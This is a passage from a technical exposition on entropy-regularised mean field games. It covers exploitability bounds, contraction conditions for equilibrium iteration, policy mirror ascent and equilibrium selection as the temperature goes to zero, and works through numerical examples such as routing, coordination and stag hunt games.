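Σₐ (μ(a) − μ′(a)) (r(a, μ) − r(a, μ′)) ≤ −c ‖μ − μ′‖²

for some c > 0. This condition is called strong monotonicity. Let μ* be the classical equilibrium and μ_η the regularised one. A player facing μ_η can gain at most η log|A| by switching to μ*, and a player facing μ* gains nothing by switching to μ_η. Adding these two inequalities and applying the condition gives

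‖μ_η − μ*‖ ≤ √( η log|A| / c ).

In terms of the share p, game (a) has c = 3, so at η = 0.1 the share can differ from its classical equilibrium value by at most 0.152. The actual difference is 0.020. In the near-tie, the rewards do not depend on the population, so c = 0 and there is no bound.

A square-root bound also holds in continuous time for games with strongly monotone interactions when the modeller smooths the players' optimisation problem directly instead of adding entropy. *Rates of convergence of finite element approximations of second-order mean field games* (2025) uses this result, which bounds the errors in the mean field and in the value function by a constant times √λ, where λ is the smoothing parameter.

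The equilibrium policy may not be unique even when the mean field is known exactly. In Cui and Koeppl's formal version of the left-or-right game, players choose again after they have reached their side, but the game ends before the second choice affects anyone's reward. Any behaviour at that point is consistent with a classical equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibrium policies, all with the same even split. The entropy term selects the one in which players choose left or right with equal probability the second time too. The distance between this policy and a classical one can be zero or large, depending on which classical equilibrium is used for the comparison.

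It is safer to infer low exploitability from closeness to a classical equilibrium than the reverse. When the transition probabilities P and the reward r vary smoothly with the mean field, a policy close enough to a classical equilibrium has low exploitability, though it may have to be very close if the horizon is long.

### Which measure to use

For predicting what individuals do, the relevant error is the distance between the regularised and classical policies. The bound on exploitability helps little here, especially when some actions are nearly equal in value. The distance is best weighted towards states that players visit often, since a classical equilibrium may leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined.

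Exploitability is the right measure for a planner who wants to know whether people will follow a recommended policy. In the near-tie, a planner who tells everyone to choose between the two actions at random, with slightly unequal probabilities, can expect little resistance, because nobody would gain more than 0.005 on average by ignoring the advice. As with an exact equilibrium, the guarantee carries over to large finite populations, where Cui and Koeppl note that the gain from deviating barely exceeds the mean field exploitability. For one-shot games with a quadratic penalty in place of entropy, *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) quantifies the extra exploitability in the finite game, including when the players learn different policies.

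Low exploitability does not guarantee that players earn what they would in the classical equilibrium, because exploitability is measured with the regularised mean field held fixed. Jeloka and colleagues computed both kinds of equilibrium for several games without the worst-case objective. In a chase between three populations on a grid, the reward was 12.13 in the classical equilibrium and 11.73 in the regularised one. In a stock-trading model fitted to Apple's share price, the reward was slightly higher in the regularised equilibrium, at 136.77 against 136.65.

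Forecasts of congestion or infection depend on the mean field, and small differences in policy can accumulate in it over time. Suppose players can permanently leave a system at any of fifty steps. In the classical equilibrium nobody leaves, while under the regularised policy 1% of those remaining leave at each step. The two policies differ by only one percentage point at each step, but after fifty steps 39% of the population has left.

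The error also depends on which part of the mean field is being forecast. In game (a) at η = 0.1, the regularised model underestimates the load on L by 3% and overestimates the load on R by 6%. At η = 1, it overestimates the load on R by 29%, which would matter to anyone using the model to plan capacity there.

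## Why best responses jump and how entropy smooths them

Adding entropy biases the equilibrium but makes the equilibrium map smoother. A smoother map helps because the simplest way to find an equilibrium is to start from some mean field and apply the map repeatedly. If the map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two mean fields closer by at least a fixed factor below one, then the game has exactly one equilibrium and each round shrinks the distance to it by at least that factor. Without entropy, the map is rarely a contraction in a game with finitely many actions, because best responses jump.

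### The jump at a tie

In the left-or-right game, all players go left if they expect 49% of the population to be there, and all go right if they expect 51%. A change of 2 percentage points in the expectation moves the whole population, so the best-response map magnifies the change by a factor of 50. Between 49.9% and 50.1% the factor is 500, and it grows without limit as the gap around 50% shrinks.

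Cui and Koeppl prove that finite games behave like this in general. A program that computes best responses needs a rule for ties, such as taking the first optimal action on the list or splitting evenly among the optimal ones. Either rule can produce only finitely many policies. They show that the equilibrium map must then be either constant or not Lipschitz, where a Lipschitz map magnifies distances by at most a fixed factor. The number of policies may be enormous (with two states, two actions and fifty steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies), but the result holds as long as it is finite.

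1. Each policy produces one mean field, so the map has finitely many possible outputs. If it is not constant, there is a smallest distance d > 0 between two different outputs.
2. Choose two mean fields μ and μ′ with different outputs, and let D be the distance between them. Join them by a straight line and cut it into N equal steps, each of length D/N.
3. The outputs at the two ends differ, so the output must change somewhere along the line. On the step where it changes, it moves by at least d.
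4. The map therefore magnifies that step by a factor of at least Nd/D. Since N can be as large as we like, no fixed multiple is large enough.

A contraction is a map with a Lipschitz constant below one, so the theorem rules out a contraction unless the map is constant. The map is constant when, for instance, one side is better whatever the others do, and the iteration then finishes in one round.

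In their work on policy mirror ascent, Yardim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the best response itself. They show that a large class of best-response rules cannot be continuous in the mean field unless they give the same response to every mean field. For rules that use finitely many policies, this follows because the set of mean fields is connected, or all in one piece. If such a rule were continuous, the mean fields that lead to each policy would form a closed set, because the limit of any sequence of them would lead to the same policy. These closed sets would not overlap, and together they would cover every mean field. A connected set cannot be divided into finitely many non-overlapping closed sets unless there is only one, so the rule could use only one policy.

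This argument rules out continuity altogether, whereas the first theorem, as stated, rules out only a Lipschitz bound. But the argument is about policies, and two different policies sometimes produce the same mean field. A jump from one to the other then causes no jump in the equilibrium map.

Changing the tie-breaking rule is not enough to make the iteration converge. If players tossed a coin at an exact tie, the even split would be a fixed point of the left-or-right game, but the population would still swing between left and right from every other starting point.

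Cui and Koeppl add that an iteration may converge even though its map is not a contraction. If players want to go where most others go, the whole population can settle on one side after a single round, although the map jumps where the population is evenly split. The map in such a game cannot be a contraction, because the game has several equilibria and a contraction has only one fixed point. Cui and Koeppl give the example of a herd that must choose one of several hunting grounds.

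### How softmax removes the jump

A change in the mean field alters the value of each action. The player turns the new values into a policy, and the population follows that policy, which produces the next mean field.

The values change smoothly with the mean field, with or without entropy. Suppose the rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the mean field. In the last period, the action values are the rewards, so they are Lipschitz. In the period before, they also depend on the log-sum-exp of the next period's values. If no action value moves by more than x, the log-sum-exp cannot move by more than x, because it increases with each value and raising all of them by x raises it by exactly x. Working backwards gives a Lipschitz constant K_Q for the action values. Akbaş and colleagues emphasise that this calculation does not depend on the temperature. The maximum in the classical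 recursion has the same property, so classical values are equally smooth.

The jump therefore comes entirely from turning values into actions. With two actions whose values differ by g, a softmax player chooses the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/η)).

The softmax probability p has slope p(1−p)/η in g, which is at most 1/(4η). If g moves from −0.01 to 0.01, a classical player switches actions, while a softmax player at η = 0.1 raises p from 47.5% to 52.5%.

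With more actions, suppose that the value of each action a rises at rate v(a). Its softmax probability then changes at rate

π(a) (v(a) − v̄) / η,

where v̄ is the average of v under π. An action gains probability only if its value rises faster than average. Adding up the absolute changes gives the average distance of v from its mean, divided by η. If every v(a) lies between −1 and 1, that average distance is at most 1, so

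Σₐ |π(a) − π′(a)| ≤ (1/η) · maxₐ |Q(a) − Q′(a)|.

Akbaş and colleagues prove this inequality and a slightly sharper one. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the policy unchanged, so the sharper version replaces the maximum with half the gap between the largest and smallest changes in value. The number of actions does not appear in either version. As η goes to zero, the factor 1/η grows without limit and the jump returns.

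The new policy then changes the mean field. Let K_M be the largest possible ratio of the change in the mean field to the change in policy that causes it. In a one-shot game K_M is 1. Over many periods it may be much larger, because a difference in early behaviour can grow with each step, as when an infection spreads.

Together, the stages of one round of the regularised map bound the change in the output mean field by a constant multiple of K_Q K_M/η times the change in the input mean field. This factor is less than one when the temperature η is high enough.

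### A threshold for finite horizons

Cui and Koeppl turn this argument into an explicit condition. For a finite horizon, the regularised equilibrium map is a contraction if

η > |A| (|A|−1) K_Q K_M q_max² / (2 q_min²),

where q_max and q_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in the reference policy. The same formula covers Boltzmann policies, with the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary action values in place of K_Q.

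With a uniform reference policy, the factor in front of K_Q K_M is 1 for two actions and 45 for ten. With two actions, a reference policy that puts 90% on one of them raises the threshold 81-fold. Both effects come from the method of proof. The inequality for softmax policies has a factor of 1 for any number of actions. It also holds for any reference policy q, because using q is equivalent to adding η log q(a) to each action value, and this term does not change with the mean field.

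Cui and Koeppl's constant K_Q is also larger than it needs to be. They fix a minimum temperature, and at every step backwards in time their estimate of K_Q gains a factor that is exponential in the horizon divided by this minimum. This factor is unnecessary because log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs.

In the left-or-right game K_Q and K_M are both 1, so the formula guarantees a contraction for η above 1. A direct calculation gives a lower threshold. If the share on the left is p, the next share is

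1 / (1 + exp((2p−1)/η)).

The map is steepest at the even split, where its slope has absolute value 1/(2η), so it is a contraction for every η above 1/2. Starting from 60% on the left at η = 1, the share on the left goes to 45.0%, 52.5% and 48.8%, and converges to 50%. At η = 0.1 it goes to 12%, 99.95% and 0.005%, and from then on almost the whole population changes sides in every round.

### Stationary games need more than a high temperature

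In stationary infinite-horizon models, the equilibrium map moves the population forward one step under the softmax best response to the current distribution μ. The result depends on μ both through this policy and directly, because μ is the population's distribution at the start of the step and the transition law may also depend on it.

Entropy weakens only the effect through the policy. With a finite horizon, this makes the map nearly constant at very high temperatures, because the population always starts from the same μ₀. In the stationary model, the policy is nearly uniform at very high temperatures, but the population dynamics under that policy may still have several stationary distributions.

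Consider two states, A and B, in which actions have no effect. If a share x of the population is in A, each player's next state is A with probability

0.1 + 0.8 x² / (x² + (1−x)²).

The population can remain for ever with about 11%, 50% or 89% in A. Since nobody's choice matters, this is true at every temperature.

Anahtarci and colleagues study stationary games with discounted rewards. They assume that the rewards and the transition law are Lipschitz in the mean field and change by a bounded amount when the state or action changes. They treat the probability distribution u over actions as the player's action, so the player chooses from a continuous set instead of a finite list. The player maximises Σₐ u(a)Q(a) + h(u), where h is a strongly concave bonus with downward curvature of at least ρ.

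The curvature limits how far the best choice can move. Let u be the best choice for values Q and u′ for values Q′. Writing down the condition for each to be optimal and adding the two gives

ρ ‖u − u′‖² ≤ Σₐ (u(a) − u′(a)) (Q(a) − Q′(a)) ≤ ‖u − u′‖ · maxₐ |Q(a) − Q′(a)|,

where ‖u − u′‖ is the sum of absolute differences. Dividing by ρ‖u − u′‖ shows that the policy changes by at most 1/ρ times the change in values. For entropy at temperature η, ρ equals η and the result is the softmax inequality again, but the argument works for other strongly concave bonuses too. In their earlier work without a bonus, Anahtarci and colleagues had to assume that the player's total value was itself strongly curved in a continuous action, which is a much more restrictive condition.

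The equilibrium map is then a contraction if the regularisation is strong enough relative to the Lipschitz constants. How strong it must be depends on the discount factor. Yardim and colleagues point out that this condition also implies that the population would settle down if players kept to any fixed policy that could be a best response.

*Average rewards.* Akbaş and colleagues make the two requirements explicit for players who maximise their long-run average reward. Their theorem uses three constants.

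- K bounds changes in the transition law. Moving to another state changes the next-state distribution by at most K, changing the action by at most 2K, and shifting the mean field by at most K times the shift.
- L bounds changes in the reward in a similar way, with L for a change of action.
- ε measures how much all transitions have in common. With probability at least ε, the next state comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the current state, action and mean field.

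One round then multiplies the distance between two mean fields by at most

K + (KL/(εη)) (1 + K/ε) + (1 − ε).

The first term is the direct response of the transition law to the population. The last is the part of an existing difference that survives one step, and it is small when players' next states depend little on where they are now. The middle term is the response of the policy, and only this term contains the temperature. For the total to be less than one, K must be below ε and the temperature must satisfy

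η > KL(ε + K) / (ε²(ε − K)).

If K is at least ε, the other two terms add up to one or more, and no temperature satisfies the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore applies only when the dynamics depend weakly on the population. In the example with states A and B, K is 1.6 and ε is 0.2, so the condition fails at every temperature. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, this failure doesn't prove that the map has more than one fixed point, but in this example it does have several.

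When both conditions hold, there is exactly one equilibrium mean field, and the iteration converges to it geometrically. The required temperature rises steeply with K. With L = 1 and ε = 0.68, it is 0.05 for K = 0.02, 0.79 for K = 0.2 and 21 for K = 0.6. The guarantee can therefore hold for weakly coupled games at temperatures low enough to keep the bias small.

### Policy mirror ascent

The methods so far compute a complete best response in every round. Yardim and colleagues replace it with a partial improvement called policy mirror ascent. Starting from the current policy π, the method finds the stable population that π produces, and the value q(s, a) of taking each action once and then continuing with π. In every state, the new policy is the distribution u that maximises

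Σₐ u(a) q(s, a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖₂² / (2α),

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The last term keeps u close to the old policy, and a larger step size α allows a bigger move. For any α, the policies that this update leaves unchanged are exactly the regularised equilibrium policies.

Yardim and colleagues assume that the population converges to a single distribution under every fixed policy. They then show that one update multiplies the distance between two policies by less than

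C/ρ + 1/(αρ),

where ρ is the strength of the regularisation and C depends on the Lipschitz constants and the discount factor. This guarantees a contraction if ρ is greater than C and α is greater than 1/(ρ − C). Smaller steps do not lower the required temperature here. Even as α goes to infinity, ρ must still exceed C.

The advantage of the method is that learning does not require a simulator that can produce data for any population distribution. Such simulators are often unavailable. For example, a city cannot rearrange all its drivers to test an algorithm. Yardim and colleagues prove that N players can learn from a single run of the actual game, each observing only their own states, actions and rewards. The players' policies approach the regularised equilibrium up to an error of order 1/√N.

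Yardim and colleagues note that the bias remains because the bonus h stays in the objective throughout. They leave open whether periodically updating a reference policy could remove the bias in stationary games.

### A routing game

Akbaş and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model of a communication network. Each user has a good or a bad connection and repeatedly chooses between a stable route, which lowers their reward by 0.50, and a second route, which lowers it by 0.20. A good connection adds 1 to the reward each period. Congestion, m, is the share of users with a bad connection, and it lowers everyone's reward by 0.4m. The probability that a user's next connection is good is the relevant value below minus 0.15m.

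| Current connection | Stable route | Cheap route |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Bad | 0.82 | 0.68 |

These numbers give K = 0.2, L = 1 and ε = 0.68, so the theorem requires a temperature above 0.793. Akbaş and colleagues use a temperature of η = 2, which guarantees a contraction factor of 0.71. Their iteration converges in 20 rounds. At the equilibrium, congestion is 0.238, and users take the cheap route 53% of the time when their connection is good and 52% when it is bad.

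The paper does not compute the classical equilibrium, but we can work it out from the same numbers. For someone who always takes the cheap route, having a good connection now is worth 1 and raises the chance of a good one next time by 0.1, so the total advantage is 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11. The stable route raises the chance of a good connection by 0.07 or 0.14, depending on the current state, which is worth 0.078 or 0.156. Both are less than the extra 0.30 it costs, so the cheap route is always better and everyone takes it in the classical equilibrium.

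If everyone takes the cheap route, congestion in the next period is 0.22 + 0.25m, where m is current congestion. Congestion then stays constant at m = 0.22/0.75, or about 0.293. The regularised model underestimates congestion by 19% because it assigns nearly half the users to a more reliable route that none of them would choose for the reward alone.

At η = 2, the regularised objective is 1.708 per period, of which only about 0.324 is reward and the other 1.384 comes from the entropy term. A user who switched permanently to the cheap route while the others carried on as before would earn 0.420, so exploitability is about 0.096, well below the general bound of η log 2, or 1.386. In the classical equilibrium, users earn 0.389 despite the greater congestion.

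The best response in this game is the same at every mean field. Congestion lowers the reward by the same amount on both routes and reduces the chance of a good connection equally everywhere, so it does not affect which route is better or by how much. The softmax policy is therefore constant too. The map is then a contraction at every temperature, including zero, where each round reduces the distance to equilibrium by a factor of four. This is consistent with Cui and Koeppl's theorem, which concerns populations that start from a fixed distribution. In a stationary game, the map can vary with the mean field even when the best response is constant.

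The next table extends the calculation to other temperatures. The only values from Akbaş and colleagues are those for η = 2, excluding exploitability and the actual contraction factor.

| η | Cheap route, good / bad connection | Congestion | Exploitability | Actual contraction factor | Factor in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 100% | 0.293 | 0 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.05 | 99% / 95% | 0.290 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 8.1 |
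| 0.8 | 57% / 55% | 0.242 | 0.088 | 0.22 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 53% / 52% | 0.238 | 0.096 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

When users must learn the action values from samples, softmax turns errors in those values into errors in the policy, and a low temperature η can make the policy errors larger. Akbaş and colleagues show that the mean squared error in the policy is at most the mean squared error in the values divided by 4η². Lowering η from 2 to 0.05 makes this bound 1,600 times larger for the same accuracy in the values. In their experiments at η = 2, the error in the mean field levelled off at about 0.04 with 100 learning steps per round and about 0.004 with 10,000.

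### Convergence against accuracy

Convergence proofs require a high temperature, which also increases the bias in the computed equilibrium. In their study of when mean field games are tractable, Yardim and colleagues object that the guarantees for stationary games all depend on heavy regularisation, which leaves a bias that does not vanish. They add that some of the results also require the population to settle down under every policy, which restricts them to games with very smooth dynamics. Cui and Koeppl also acknowledge the conflict, and say that whether one temperature can give both convergence and a small bias depends on the game and the reference policy.

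The routing game illustrates the objection. The general bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.05 only if η is at most 0.072, one eleventh of the smallest value the convergence theorem allows. At the convergence threshold, the bound on exploitability is 0.55, which is more than users earn per period in the classical equilibrium. Someone relying on the two theorems alone would learn almost nothing about the original game. The actual bias is smaller than the bound, but users still choose each route with nearly equal probability.

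The thresholds are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the routing game, the iteration would have worked at η = 0.05, where congestion is within about 1% of its classical value, and Cui and Koeppl's experiments also converged below their guaranteed temperature. However, the routing game was easy to solve without entropy, so it is not evidence that entropy helps at low temperatures. Testing that requires a game in which best responses jump.

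The crowding game in which L is better by 2 − 3p, where p is the share choosing L, is a better test. Cui and Koeppl's formula guarantees convergence above η = 2, and a direct calculation shows that the map is a contraction above η = 0.75. Below about 0.73, the iteration fails to converge because the map is so steep at the equilibrium that each round moves the population further away from it. At that threshold, the regularised equilibrium has a share of 0.58 on L, compared with 0.67 in the classical equilibrium. The regularised equilibrium at η = 0.1 is closer, with a share of 0.65, but repeated best response does not converge to it. A sharper proof would not remove this conflict between convergence and accuracy for the simplest algorithm in this game.

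A different algorithm can find the equilibrium at η = 0.1 from any starting point. In each round, the population moves only a fifth of the way towards its new response, which reduces its distance from the equilibrium to at most 0.8 times the previous value. The steps must become smaller as the temperature falls, roughly in proportion to η. The method works because crowding makes the response always pull the population back towards the equilibrium. For games with monotone rewards and a transition law that does not depend on the population, Yardim and colleagues cite methods that converge without any entropy.

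No algorithm is likely to solve every regularised game quickly at low temperatures. Finding equilibria has been proved PPAD-complete when the only assumption is that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with many players, for which no efficient method is known. A regularised equilibrium has exploitability of at most ηT log|A| in the original game over T periods, so a method that solved every regularised game quickly at any low temperature would also quickly give accurate approximate equilibria of the original games. The thresholds for individual games may be far higher than necessary, but some games must be hard to solve at low temperatures unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

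## Games with several equilibria: which ones survive

At a high enough temperature, the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Becherer, Reisinger and Tam (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Mean-field games of speedy information access with observation costs*, for games in which players can pay to receive information sooner, such as medical test results. But the classical game may have several equilibria, and a single regularised equilibrium cannot represent them all. According to *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025), most work on mean field games has aimed to prove that the equilibrium is unique, while the number of known games with several equilibria keeps growing.

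### A coordination game

Let the reward be p for L and 1−p for R, where p is the share of players choosing L. This is the left-or-right game with the sign of the reward reversed, so players now want to be where the others are. It has three classical equilibria: everyone on L (p = 1), everyone on R (p = 0) and an even split. The even split is unstable because if 51% of players are on L, L has the higher reward and is every player's best response.

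With plain entropy, an equilibrium share solves p = F(p), where

F(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p−1)/η)).

The even split is an equilibrium at every temperature. As in the left-or-right game, F is steepest there, with a slope of 1/(2η). F is therefore a contraction when η is above 1/2, and the even split is then the only equilibrium.

For η below 1/2, the slope of F at the even split exceeds one, so F(p) is greater than p just above p = 1/2. But F(1) is less than 1, so F(p) must equal p again somewhere between 1/2 and 1. This happens only once, because F is concave above 1/2. By symmetry, there is another solution below 1/2.

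| η | Equilibrium shares on L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5, 0.99995 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 |
| 0.45 | 0.237, 0.5, 0.763 |
| 0.5 and above | 0.5 |

Strong regularisation therefore removes the two stable equilibria and keeps the unstable one, the even split. It also makes the even split attracting, so repeated best response converges to it from any starting point when η is above 1/2. Players get a payoff of only 1/2 there, compared with 1 when everyone makes the same choice. Exploitability does not measure this loss, because the even split is an exact classical equilibrium and so has zero exploitability.

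Two-player games behave similarly. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) studies players who learn the values of their actions and choose between them by softmax. In games with several Nash equilibria, learning can have three resting points at low temperatures but only one above a critical temperature.

### Entropy as artificial crowding

Taking logarithms in the softmax formula shows that in a one-shot game with plain entropy, a regularised equilibrium is a distribution μ for which

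r(a, μ) − η log μ(a)

is the same for every action a. This is also the condition for a classical equilibrium of a game with an extra reward of −η log μ(a), which falls as more players choose a. Entropy therefore has the same effect on the equilibrium as a crowding cost. In the coordination game, the advantage of L over R becomes

2p − 1 − η log( p/(1−p) ).

The first part rises with p at rate 2, and the last part falls at a rate of at least 4η. Crowding therefore dominates at every p once η exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as before.

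Games with enough crowding of their own have a unique equilibrium without any entropy. The monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions, in a strict form for one-shot games, is weaker than strong monotonicity and requires only that

Σₐ (μ(a) − μ′(a)) (r(a, μ) − r(a, μ′)) < 0 whenever μ ≠ μ′.

With two actions, the monotonicity condition requires the advantage of L to fall as more people choose L. This implies that the classical equilibrium is unique. If μ and μ′ were two different equilibria, a player facing either one could not gain by switching to the strategy in the other, and adding these two inequalities would contradict the condition.

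A similar argument works over several periods if the transition law does not depend on the mean field and the reward splits into two terms, one that depends on the player's state and action and another that depends on the player's state and the mean field. The second term must satisfy the condition, with states in place of actions.

A uniqueness proof based on monotonicity also applies at temperature zero, so the original game has only one equilibrium. If the proof requires a high temperature, the original game may still have several. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves uniqueness at every temperature, including zero, for games in which players choose when to stop, under an additional assumption.

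### Entropy can also add equilibria

Raising the temperature can increase the number of equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) finds games, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that have one Nash equilibrium but several softmax equilibria at some positive temperatures.

The same can happen in a population when the reference policy is far from the classical equilibrium. Suppose L is better than R by 0.1 + 2p, where p is the share of players choosing L. In the only classical equilibrium, everyone chooses L. If the reference policy puts 2% on L and η = 0.25, there are three regularised equilibria, at p = 0.040, 0.370 and 0.988. An iteration that starts from the reference policy settles at the first, where 96% of players choose R even though L is always better. At η = 0.1, only an equilibrium close to p = 1 remains.

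### Following the equilibrium as the temperature falls

One can start at a high temperature, where the equilibrium is easy to find, and follow it as the temperature falls. This leads to a classical equilibrium, but it may be a bad one.

In a stag hunt, a player can join a group hunt (L), which pays more when more people join, or hunt alone (R) for a fixed reward. If a fraction p of players choose L, then L pays 3p and R pays 2. The classical equilibria are p = 0, p = 2/3 and p = 1. Players earn 3 if everyone chooses L and 2 if everyone chooses R.

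When the temperature η is very high, the share of players choosing L in the regularised equilibrium is just under 1/2. This share falls to 0.402 at η = 2, 0.196 at η = 1, 0.020 at η = 0.5 and about 0.0003 at η = 0.25. In the limit as η goes to 0, everyone chooses R and earns 2.

The path cannot cross p = 1/2. A softmax player chooses L half the time only if both actions have the same payoff, but when half the population is on L, the payoff is 1.5 for L and 2 for R. An even split is therefore not an equilibrium at any temperature. Each temperature has exactly one equilibrium below 1/2, and it moves continuously as η changes, so a path that starts below 1/2 stays there, and the only classical equilibrium it can reach is p = 0.

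The better outcome has regularised equilibria close to it at low temperatures. Two more equilibria appear when η falls below about 0.32, and at η = 0.25 they have shares of 0.765 and 0.976. An algorithm that starts at η = 0.25 with everyone on L converges to the equilibrium at 0.976, but one that starts at a high temperature and cools slowly never reaches it.

Economists have long used this kind of path to choose between equilibria in finite games. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) studies players who choose according to estimates of their rewards that contain random errors. With one common error distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, and the resulting "logit equilibrium" satisfies the same equations as a regularised equilibrium with plain entropy. The paper shows that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash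 equilibria as the errors vanish. In almost every game, the path that starts from uniform play leads to one of them.

The coordination game with rewards p and 1−p is one of the exceptions. Its path forks at η = 1/2, and because the game is symmetric, nothing determines which branch to follow. A slight advantage for one side would determine the branch.

*Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) extends the method to other smooth response rules and studies two-player symmetric games in detail. The symmetric logit equilibria of such a game are exactly the regularised equilibria of a population whose members meet in random pairs, so the results also apply to one-shot mean field games of this type. With two actions, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone plays the action that does better against a population split evenly between the two (R in the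 stag hunt).

With three actions, this simple rule fails. In one of Zhang's examples, the rewards for playing each action (rows) against each action (columns) are

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Action 1 is the best response whenever at least half the population plays it, a common generalisation of risk dominance. Action 3 is the best response to uniform play. Yet the logit path ends with everyone playing action 2.

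Which equilibrium learners reach can also depend on how the temperature changed along the way, so the final temperature alone is not enough to predict it (*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, 2020). *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) models a population locked into a wasteful technology. When a share x uses that technology, its payoff is x − γ and the alternative's is 1 − x, where γ is the extra cost of the wasteful one. The game has two stable equilibria, one where everyone uses the wasteful technology and one where everyone uses the alternative. For γ = 0.2, the equilibrium near x = 1 disappears once the temperature η exceeds about 0.29. A designer can therefore move the population to the better technology by temporarily raising the temperature above that level, and the population stays there when the temperature falls again. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*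 (2017) describes the same heating and cooling in a game between two populations.

### What is guaranteed in the limit

In the finite model, suppose that P and r are continuous in the mean field. Let ηₙ be a sequence of temperatures that tends to zero, and let (πₙ, μₙ) be a regularised equilibrium at temperature ηₙ with plain entropy. If these pairs converge to (π, μ), then (π, μ) is a classical equilibrium.

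1. The bound on exploitability gives J(πₙ, μₙ) ≥ J(π′, μₙ) − ηₙ T log|A| for every policy π′.
2. J is continuous, so letting n go to infinity gives J(π, μ) ≥ J(π′, μ). The limit therefore satisfies the optimality condition.
3. Each μₙ equals M(πₙ), and M is continuous, so μ = M(π). The limit therefore satisfies the consistency condition too.

The proof also works for a fixed reference policy that gives every action positive probability, with log(1/q_min) in place of log|A|.

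A sequence of regularised equilibria need not converge as the temperature tends to zero. In the coordination game, for example, it can alternate between the equilibrium near p = 1 and the one near p = 0. But the set of policies is closed and bounded, so every such sequence has a convergent subsequence, whose limit is a classical equilibrium. So at low enough temperatures, every regularised equilibrium is close to some classical one. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of regularised equilibria, with temperatures tending to zero, that stayed a fixed distance from all classical equilibria but had a subsequence converging to one.

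Cui and Koeppl prove a related theorem for N-player games. Suppose P and r are Lipschitz in the mean field, and take any sequence of regularised equilibria whose temperatures tend to zero. For every ε > 0, there is a point in the sequence and a population size beyond which the regularised policy, used by every player, is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-player game.

The proof is harder because the theorem does not assume that the sequence converges. Cui and Koeppl first fix a mean field and show that the probability of choosing any suboptimal action tends to zero, so the softmax policy's values approach the optimal values. They then show that this convergence is uniform over all mean fields. Their theorem also covers Boltzmann policies, to which the entropy bound on exploitability does not apply.

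### Equilibria that no regularised equilibrium approaches

The converse of the limit theorem is false. Let L pay p and R pay 0. If everyone chooses R, then L also pays 0, so nobody can gain by switching and p = 0 is a classical equilibrium. A regularised equilibrium with plain entropy satisfies

log( p/(1−p) ) = p/η.

The right-hand side is positive, so p is above 1/2 at every temperature and no regularised equilibrium comes near p = 0. The share on L is 0.659 at η = 1 and 0.99995 at η = 0.1, and it tends to 1 as η goes to zero. The same limit holds for any other fixed reference policy that gives L positive probability, and the equilibrium share on L is then always above the reference share.

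Discarding this equilibrium can be reasonable, because if even a few players choose L by mistake, L becomes strictly better and everyone wants to switch. But the equilibrium may describe a real trap, such as a messaging service that nobody joins because nobody else has. A modeller who wants to know whether the population can get stuck would miss that possibility by solving only regularised games.

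Entropy does not always remove equilibria that depend on players never making mistakes. Suppose action A pays the share of players choosing C, B pays 0, and C pays −1. A is better than B whenever anyone chooses C, so if players occasionally make mistakes, no one should choose B. But in the regularised equilibrium, the share choosing C is at most exp(−1/η), which shrinks much faster than the temperature η as η falls to 0. A's advantage over B therefore becomes negligible relative to η, and in the limit half the population still chooses B. For games played in several stages, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, address this problem with a perturbed version of the logit path whose limits are guaranteed to be robust to small mistakes.

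Some equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria only because players are indifferent. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) analyses a game in which three players each choose one of two sides and want to be in the minority. If the first two players choose opposite sides, the third loses either way, so it can randomise in any proportion. Of the equilibria in which the third player randomises, only the one with equal probabilities is a limit of logit equilibria.

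### Ties against a fixed mean field

For a fixed mean field μ, there is a simple rule for how entropy breaks ties. In their work on policy mirror ascent, Yardim and colleagues note that as the temperature falls to zero, the regularised best response approaches the classically optimal policy with the most total entropy, discounted over time in their model. To see why, let π_η be the regularised best response to μ and π* any classically optimal policy. Then

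J(π_η, μ) + η H(π_η, μ) ≥ J(π*, μ) + η H(π*, μ) and J(π*, μ) ≥ J(π_η, μ).

Adding these inequalities and dividing by η gives H(π_η, μ) ≥ H(π*, μ). At every temperature, the regularised best response therefore has at least as much entropy as every classically optimal policy, and so does its limit.

In the limit, a player at the fork with nine exits takes the direct branch only 10% of the time, because the policy with the most entropy makes all ten complete routes equally likely.

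The rule determines how players respond to a given mean field, but not which equilibrium the population approaches, because the mean field also changes with the temperature. In the crowding game where L is better by 2 − 3p, the highest-entropy optimal policy against the classical mean field is an even split. Yet the regularised equilibria approach the classical share of 2/3, because L keeps a small advantage at each positive temperature, and that advantage goes to zero at the same rate as the temperature.

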